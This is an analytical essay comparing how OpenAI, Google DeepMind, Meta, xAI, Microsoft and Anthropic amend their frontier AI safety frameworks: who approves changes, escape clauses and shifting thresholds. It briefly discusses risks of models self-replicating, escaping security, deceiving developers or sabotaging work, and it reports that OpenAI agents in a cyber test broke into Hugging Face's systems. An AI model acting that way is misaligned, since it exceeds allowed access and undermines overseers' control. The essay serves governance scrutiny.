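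OpenAI's argument is reasonable for models of that kind, because no single company can protect the public from cheap and competent propaganda. It is much weaker for the old critical level, which covered models able to persuade "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets. The old rules barred further development of a model that remained at this level after mitigation, but the new framework has no threshold for it.

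The changes to autonomy had a similar effect. In 2023, a model reached the critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape the company's security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a change that doubled computing efficiency. The 2025 threshold for self-improvement requires a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is progress equivalent to the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the old pace. A single doubling of efficiency would fall well short of the 2025 threshold. If a model became able to replicate itself, the listed response is to convert that ability into a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI would first have to amend its framework.

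OpenAI also changed some thresholds within the categories it kept. It raised the threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats. A model that did this used to count as High even if the threat was weak. The new High threshold covers only help for novices with known threats, and the new Critical threshold requires the expert's new threat to be highly dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold, which used to require working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects" and now requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

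OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That explanation fits poorly with the 2023 text, which allowed the release only of models that scored medium or below after mitigation. The new rule sets no score and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI reasonably called its earlier method of rerunning the capability tests on the protected model flawed, since a model that refuses test questions may still answer a user who gets around its refusals. But without a score, outsiders have no comparable way to check whether the safeguards are sufficient.

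Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. A comparison of the two versions supports the warning, since at least two changes are missing from the changelog's twelve entries. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but in 2025 it promised outside testing where it judged this warranted and where it was "available and feasible". It also dropped its 2023 promise to run new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The changelog does include OpenAI's decision to give less priority to safety drills, which the earlier version had recommended at least yearly.

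### The escape clause

The April 2025 version also added an escape clause, headed "Marginal risk". For example, if a rival published the weights of a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, without any filters, OpenAI could lower the biology safeguards it requires of its own models through the following steps.

1. It rigorously confirms that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
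2. It assesses that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The clause doesn't specify who must judge whether these conditions hold, and it doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to agree. It uses "we" throughout, so presumably the usual chain of authority applies and the chief executive decides after the advisory group makes a recommendation.

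Confirmation is fairly easy when a rival has published its model's weights, because anyone can test them. The clause also covers models a rival has developed but not released, although OpenAI's public summary mentions only releases. Confirmation is harder for unreleased models because OpenAI would depend on whatever it could learn about the rival's private tests and security.

The condition on overall risk leaves the most room for interpretation. If the rival's release had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%, and OpenAI's adjustment would raise it to 3.2%, management could plausibly decide that the further increase was not meaningful. If four more companies reasoned the same way and each added another 0.2 percentage points, the chance would reach 4%, and the clause sets no limit on the total.

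The requirement that OpenAI keep stronger safeguards than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but if the rival has none, almost any filter would meet it. OpenAI also doesn't specify who would receive the information that validates its claim. Public acknowledgement is the only condition outsiders could observe directly, but the clause sets no deadline for it and doesn't require OpenAI to name the rival. The clause is still narrower than Anthropic's of October 2024, which a forecast about a competitor could trigger.

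OpenAI may be able to take a rival's conduct into account without using the clause. When the advisory group assesses ordinary safeguards, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. If another company released a dangerous model, weaker safeguards could therefore look sufficient without a formal adjustment, and the duty to publicly acknowledge an adjustment would not apply.

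It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. The company did not invoke it in its announcements about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, and instead defended the release under the ordinary rule.

### A clarification in a model's safety report

In February 2026 OpenAI settled a dispute about the framework's meaning without amending it. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that this level required, and that this broke California law. Such safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

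Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI held that the safeguards applied only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning long sequences of actions without human direction.

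The April 2025 text offers some support for each side. Its list of safeguards for High cybersecurity capability requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. But the neighbouring description of the risk refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule from the start. However, it published that reading in a document about the model that needed it, and the revision clause did not require the advisory group to review a clarification as it would an amendment.

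### Astra and the update that was due first

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to such a model. The framework's default was that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

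In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security and paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

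On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

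These measures were burdensome, and OpenAI disclosed a good deal about them, but it is harder to tell whether they satisfied the rule on halting development. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt applies only once a model has reached the threshold, and that it had specified the necessary controls by 1 September. A critic could reply that the framework still described safeguards only for the High level, and that some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was designing stricter safeguards. The framework does not settle the matter because it does not state where OpenAI must specify a Critical standard, who must approve it, or whether OpenAI must publish it.

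OpenAI released Astra without first making the update it had said it expected to make, and an "expectation" doesn't bind anyone. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to release. The April 2025 version of the framework, its second, still appears to be the latest, and OpenAI applied that version's definition of the Critical threshold to Astra.

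### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document with its own revision clause, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It was written to meet the company's obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

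The compliance framework, designed for regulators, counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths. The compliance framework also covers "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference, which includes part of what OpenAI had earlier removed under the name of persuasion. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

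Section 7 sets out how the compliance framework may change. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel or executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and works with other staff to decide which updates are needed to keep the framework adequate. The company must also assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, based on factors the legal department considers.

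Putting lawyers in charge makes sense for a document meant to satisfy the law. However, their expertise is in what regulators demand, which may be less than a safety researcher would want. A researcher can propose a stricter rule, but section 7 does not require anyone to respond.

OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its justifications in a changelog within 30 days of the update.

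Presenting a change for oversight is not the same as getting it approved. Section 7 mentions no vote, and does not specify whether the presentation comes before or after the change, or what happens if a board objects. Its heading refers to an "update and approval process", but the section does not say who approves. The Irish directors have a strong reason to pay attention, since their company is responsible for compliance in Europe, but under the text they can object to a change without having the power to refuse it.

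The changelog rule is firmer than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because it sets a deadline and requires reasons. It still allows OpenAI to apply a new rule on 1 June and explain it on 1 July, whereas Anthropic has to publish a change to its policy by the day it takes effect. OpenAI does not define "material", so somebody inside the company must decide which changes go to the boards and into the changelog. The deadline also covers only the compliance framework. The promises that go beyond the law are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can amend without any deadline for telling the public.

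### The attorneys general's conditions

The committee also has powers from outside both frameworks. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and set conditions.

According to Delaware's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board and can "oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology. It can also stop the release of a new product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Under the independence condition listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must have, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. The state must also receive advance notice of significant changes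 in corporate governance. That phrase most naturally refers to who controls the company and probably would not cover raising a threshold for biological weapons.

Under the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security, including in connection with the committee's decisions. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, so the rule is stricter than the one for Anthropic's directors. But it applies to the company's board, and under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive makes the first decision on an amendment.

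Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in the Inquirer's report because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's power to stop a release could still give it influence over the framework's text. If management raised a threshold to allow a model's release, the committee could block the release until management restored the old threshold. But the committee would have to know about the change before the launch, and neither framework sets a deadline for management to tell it.

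## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft: what their clauses say about change

Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its framework, and OpenAI leaves the decision to its chief executive. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft don't name anyone who can approve changes in the governance provisions of their current frameworks. Microsoft and Meta each identify an executive who reviews or carries out updates, Google DeepMind refers to unnamed governance bodies, and xAI doesn't mention the matter. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also let other developers' models affect how strictly they treat their own, so an obligation can loosen without a revision.

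### Google DeepMind: review by unnamed bodies

Google DeepMind (2024) called the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly". New versions followed in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists all four. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that the April version, 3.1, was still the newest on the list in September 2026. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses that model against the two kinds of threshold in version 3.1.

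Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company reviews at least once a year whether the framework works and whether staff are following it. It does so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that either is not the case. Afterwards the company may change its thresholds, tests or safeguards, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version.

Google DeepMind does not specify whether reviewers can refuse a change to its policy or whether they see it before it takes effect, so a review could mean a vote that management has to win or a short item at a quarterly meeting. A model that has reached a threshold may be released to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but the policy gives no one the power to block an amendment that would make the model easier to release.

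Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, an early warning set a little below a critical level. They were the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. These roles did not give the councils a say in the framework's wording.

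Version 3.1 names none of the three. Its change log lists a description of internal governance as an addition, but the description's three sentences mention only clearly allocated responsibilities, escalation procedures, and legal, compliance and safety reviews.

Because the framework names no bodies, Google can reorganize the people who apply it without amending it. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were to move from DeepMind in September 2026 to the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations. If the report is correct, the assessors have moved to a department with a very different main job without any change to the framework's text.

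Google DeepMind can also move its alert thresholds without revising the framework, because the text does not specify where they are set. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan. If it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but the company would be changing it just after a model had reached it, and version 3.1 no longer says who approves the plan.

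### One security recommendation in four versions

Google DeepMind's security recommendations for models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have become stricter over time. Version 1.0 of its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) did not recommend a security level for this or any other threshold. Version 2.0 added these recommendations, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would help identify where protection against theft mattered most. It recommended level 2 for the weapons threshold, on a scale developed by RAND, a research organization. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, kept that level.

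Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+", and did the same for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks or manipulate people at scale. The new level starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams dedicated to insider risk and a round-the-clock response to incidents. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had loosened its security standard by excluding threats from insiders with access to its systems.

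The change log explains the increase only as protection against "non-state actors and insider threats". The framework adds that leaked weights could do great damage because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be very good at stealing the weights. This explains why Google DeepMind did not recommend an even higher level, but not what had made level 2 inadequate since September.

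Google DeepMind has given fuller reasons for some versions of its framework than for others. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as covering more risks and refining the assessment process. Google DeepMind updated that post for version 3.1. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the only version without its own press release. However, version 3.1 came with a list of six changes, while the change log gives only dates for the three earlier versions. Google DeepMind does not promise a redline, so readers have to compare the documents to see exactly what changed.

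### Meta: a new framework under a new name

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework. The old framework's last version was 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, dates to 14 July 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the replacement as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

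Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for updates. Meta requires the Chief AI Officer's approval to deploy a model, but not to update the framework. In practice, a director would be unlikely to publish a new framework against a superior's wishes. The board of directors oversees compliance in general but has no stated role in revisions. Meta promises to review the framework at least annually and to update it "as appropriate".

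In its old framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model at the critical level, and would not release one at the high level until it had reduced the risk to moderate. The new framework replaces these instructions with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because Meta still makes further development of a critical model conditional on keeping catastrophic risks within acceptable levels. However, the new text suggests that development would continue with safeguards rather than stop.

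Other changes made the framework stricter. Meta added loss of control over AI systems to the risks the framework covers. It also widened the critical level to include models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if nobody outside the company uses them.

Meta's policy covers only outcomes that meet four criteria, similar to OpenAI's criteria for its Tracked Categories. Meta says it might remove outcomes that no longer meet them. Meta would decide whether an outcome still qualifies, but a critic could at least ask which criterion a removed outcome had failed, a question that a company with no criteria would not have to answer.

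Some of Meta's tests have numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model stays in the lowest tier if it scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high until it has taken harder tests. In biology, Meta gives the example of a refusal test on which a model with safeguards must respond safely to at least 80% of the questions, and to at least 40% when the tester uses common tricks to get around those safeguards.

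Numbers like these make it harder to loosen a policy quietly, since anyone can notice if 80% becomes 60%. Meta also says it may change the tests it uses to measure its safeguards and "update this Framework accordingly". Anthropic, by contrast, removed specific tests from its policy in October 2024. Meta still leaves itself some flexibility by calling the biology figures illustrative and saying it has no fixed set of tests for every model.

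Meta mentions the framework's former title in the introduction but does not list what has changed since. The AGORA archive holds an unofficial copy of version 1.1 without most of its footnotes.

### xAI: a broad right to change course

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has the least specific clause of the four. In August 2025 xAI (2025) planned to "continuously review and adjust" what it then called its Risk Management Framework. The version of December 2025, in which xAI (2025) renamed the document and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, used the same words.

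In the current version of its framework, effective 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) writes that "we may change our approach over time" as it gains experience and insight into future models. Google DeepMind's framework has an almost identical sentence. But xAI does not adopt Google DeepMind's yearly deadline or its review by governance bodies, and says only that it will review the framework "periodically". It does set yearly deadlines for related tasks, including a full risk assessment of its models and a review of its security goal. xAI does not say who approves a revision, whether it will explain the change, or how much notice it will give.

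In both the August and December versions of its policy, xAI said it outlined "quantitative thresholds". Under the August 2025 version, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lied in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test called MASK. The limits were not demanding, but an outsider could check them.

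The June 2026 version of xAI's framework contains no numerical thresholds and gives no reason for leaving the numbers out. It describes how xAI decides "whether the threshold has been reached" and mentions "risk tiers", but defines neither. xAI may well still use numerical limits internally, in which case it could relax one without changing the published framework.

xAI takes a similar liberty with its safeguards. After listing safety training, standing instructions to the model and filters, it adds that it may depart from the list to make "additional improvements". Since xAI decides what counts as an improvement, it can change its protective measures first and the document later, or never. The 2025 versions are still on xAI's website, but the current one does not refer readers to them.

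### Microsoft: a deadline for publication

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's compliance framework, has the clearest publication rule of the four. Microsoft publishes material revisions within 30 days of adoption, and may publish them on the day of adoption "where appropriate". The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews every update before adoption. At least once every twelve months, staff discuss how the framework might need to improve.

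Microsoft does not say that the officer can reject an update. It is more explicit about model releases, on which the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Internal audit and the board also oversee the framework, but Microsoft does not mention a vote on changes. Like OpenAI, Microsoft does not define "material".

METR quotes the equivalent clause from Microsoft's first version, of February 2025, in which Microsoft promised a discussion every six months and publication at the time of adoption where appropriate. Microsoft has since doubled the interval between discussions and set a deadline for publication, which had been discretionary.

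The change log covers the first of these in one line, as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This entry identifies the commitment and gives a reason, but readers have to find the old text to learn that reviews have become less frequent, so it would fail Zhu's stricter test. The log omits the new publication deadline, even though that change is an improvement.

Microsoft has a written rule for replacing some of its tests. It screens models with general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and gives those that show frontier capabilities a deeper assessment. A benchmark qualifies for the screen only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so Microsoft has to find harder benchmarks as models improve, regardless of how the change affects its next release. The deeper assessment, which decides the risk rating, uses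 qualitative thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" that leave much more to judgement.

### When other companies' models count

None of the four frameworks has an escape clause like OpenAI's section on marginal risk, but three contain wording that can have the same effect.

Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest. Version 2.0 stated that whether the company adopted the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 omits that sentence, but Google DeepMind still describes its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, "of limited social utility" if others ignore them. The company may also accept a lower security level for its own model after finding that its existing measures "match or exceed" those protecting other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles.

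Suppose a Gemini model crosses the weapons threshold, where the recommended security level is 2+, but Google protects the model's weights at level 2. If a competitor also protects a similar model at level 2, Google DeepMind can find its own security adequate and carry on. The competitor can reason the same way about Google, so both may stay at level 2 indefinitely while Google DeepMind's framework still recommends 2+.

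Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not have to announce the adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It also does not say whether the comparison is with the competitor with the strongest safeguards or the one with the weakest.

Google DeepMind's wording covers both rivals that have published their weights and rivals that only offer their models as an online service. The argument for such comparisons is good in the first case, because attackers can download the published weights, so guarding an equivalent model at great expense prevents little harm. It is much weaker in the second, because the rival's weights are still secret, however poorly guarded, and a thief who takes Google's gains something that was not available before.

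Google DeepMind also considers other public models when it decides whether its filters and monitoring protect against misuse well enough for release. It reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk if a similar model is available with weaker protection. It does not list this factor for models that could automate AI research or evade human control.

Microsoft makes the comparison earlier, when it rates a model, by considering how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, including models with published weights. If another company publishes a model that can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon, an equally capable Microsoft model adds little. Microsoft could then rate its model medium instead of high, which would exempt it from further review before release even though the risk to society had risen.

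Google DeepMind and Meta avoid this problem by measuring a model's contribution against a world without advanced AI, a baseline that a competitor's release does not change. But one of Meta's two tests for the critical level is whether deploying a model could "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model can hardly do that if a rival's model would serve just as well. Such a model could still count as high, so Meta would still have to apply safeguards before deployment, but the stricter condition on further development might not apply.

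xAI has no passage in its June 2026 framework that ties its safeguards to what other developers do. Its criteria for acceptable risk are so general that it would scarcely need one.

### The four clauses compared

"Not stated" in the table means only that the company's published provisions on governance and updates do not cover the point. The company may have an internal procedure that it has not described.

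| | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | xAI (June 2026) | Microsoft (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change | Not stated. Unnamed governance bodies review the new version | Not stated. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates, under the Chief AI Officer | Not stated | Not stated. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before adoption |
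| Outside consultation on changes | Not stated. The yearly review draws on research and industry forums | Not stated. Outside experts help to identify threats "where appropriate" | Not stated | Not stated. Outside experts advised on the list of dangerous capabilities |
| Stated reasons | Brief change log for version 3.1, blog posts for earlier versions | Blog post announcing the new framework | Not stated | Brief change log, with reasons for some entries |
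| Archive of versions | All four on the company's website | Not stated. AGORA has an unofficial copy of version 1.1 | Not stated. The 2025 versions are still on the company's website | Not stated. The change log dates the first version |
| Notice period | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No advance notice required. Material revisions are public within 30 days after adoption |

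## Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic made its competitors' behaviour central to its safety policy. It had previously promised to hold a model back if its safeguards fell short, subject to an escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes some fairly modest promises that hold whatever competitors do, and turns the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

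Anthropic's main argument was that no company can make AI safe alone. It said that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### What version 3.0 changed

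Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the old commitment to pause as implied. That is fair for the higher safety levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined. But for ASL-3, the level already in force, the commitment to pause training was explicit.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards are not ready | Equally protective temporary measures or, failing that, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights. Training of comparable models pauses until security is sufficient | No general duty to pause. Anthropic must delay in two competitive situations |
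| ASL-3 protections | Required unless a model is clearly below the threshold | Anthropic will maintain or improve them, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Left to a higher level, not yet defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | Two. At the lower one, Anthropic owed a written case that it had mitigated the risks of misaligned models | One, at the old higher level. No duty to write such a case |
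| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| When the board and the Trust learn of the executives' decision | Before Anthropic goes ahead | Promptly after the executives approve a Risk Report |

Version 3.0 sets Anthropic's plans beside its recommendations, so readers can see the gap. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such teams could not exploit the model, even by stealing it. This would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

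Two of the new promises can still require Anthropic to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's own protection is weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where some companies are careful and others are not, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. A third promise, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, does not require any delay.

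Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, observe that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep the promises it still makes unconditionally.

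### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

In place of the commitments it dropped, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on protecting the company against the best-equipped attackers. Another was to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress towards them.

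Anthropic can also revise the goals in its Roadmap. Under version 3.0, it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because the company failed to reach it. The board and the Trust receive the Roadmap, but the policy does not require either to approve a change. Security targets in the policy can change only with the board's approval, so moving them into the Roadmap gave management more control over them. Anthropic keeps old Roadmaps online and must report changes and missed goals in its next Risk Report.

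The first revision came after five weeks. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. It had also finished an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. This is how a roadmap should work, but Anthropic had met both goals, so the revision doesn't show what it would do if it were about to miss one.

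Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly released models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. For each threat, Anthropic must describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and, where relevant, judge whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund regard the coverage of internal models as an advance, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

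The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on releasing a model. One reader pointed out that the policy requires them to weigh risks against benefits but doesn't require them to follow the result. Under the current text, they could publish a finding that the risks outweigh the benefits and still release the model.

The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. No earlier version of the policy gave the trustees a comparable veto.

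### How Anthropic made the change

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy and started arguing for a rewrite the following month. The revision clause required the board's approval, but Anthropic's announcement does not describe the vote or the trustees' advice.

Anthropic explained in the announcement why it wanted the change. It credited the old policy with leading it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and with encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals of the danger, which mostly did not happen. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high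 either, and stronger models became available before longer laboratory studies could finish.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. Outsiders would have found that much harder to notice, and the company deserves some credit for choosing the more visible option.

The formal record gives less detail. The old clause required Anthropic to record "any differences" in a changelog, but the entry for version 3.0, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to the announcement. The announcement does not mention that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, a change for which Williams and Freund found no explanation. It also does not mention that Anthropic had dropped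 a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection.

### Why Anthropic did not invoke its escape clause

The old escape clause depended on a competitor's dangerous conduct, and according to Anthropic, the situation it feared had not arisen by February 2026. Anthropic therefore probably could not use the clause yet, but it could amend its policy at any time.

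Karnofsky had considered writing the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He did not think this would have been obviously wrong, but he gave several reasons against it. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous. Other companies might instead learn that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. He thought changing the policy at the last possible moment would send a worse signal than changing it early and explaining why.

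If Anthropic had invoked the clause, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and push for regulation, but the clause did not specify when or to whom it had to make the acknowledgement. METR had proposed a much starker admission in 2023.

Some of these duties remain in the Risk Reports. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of what its rivals are doing, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. These requirements are more detailed than the old clause, but an admission in a routine report is likely to attract less attention than an announcement that the company is suspending its own rules. Williams and Freund expect a report of unacceptable risk to cause less of a reaction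 than the breach of a pledge to pause.

They still prefer the rewrite. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and evaded it once it applied, or openly dropped it and offered something else. They consider the last option the most honest.

### Did the old rules distort risk assessment?

Karnofsky's first complaint about the old policy is that it affected judgement inside the company. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at enormous cost and, he believed, with little benefit to the public. He therefore felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected Risk Reports to be more candid if an unwelcome conclusion did not automatically force the company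 to slow down or stop.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models this capable. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

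A critic drew the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account. If the prospect of a pause pressured Anthropic to understate risk, the critic argued, that was a reason to doubt whether the company could regulate itself, and it had responded by committing to even less. The commercial pressure would remain, and would grow as models became more powerful. The critic also thought that a developer had more reason for caution if nobody could measure the danger well.

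Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, such as people feel when they have to admit a mistake, not instructions from executives. He also rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless.

Both arguments have some force. Removing the penalty for an honest finding should make honest findings more likely. But a finding of high risk no longer protects anyone by itself, because the executives can report it and continue. Having people who were not under pressure make the finding would have dealt with the distortion and kept the pause, but Karnofsky thought suitable outside reviewers were still hard to find.

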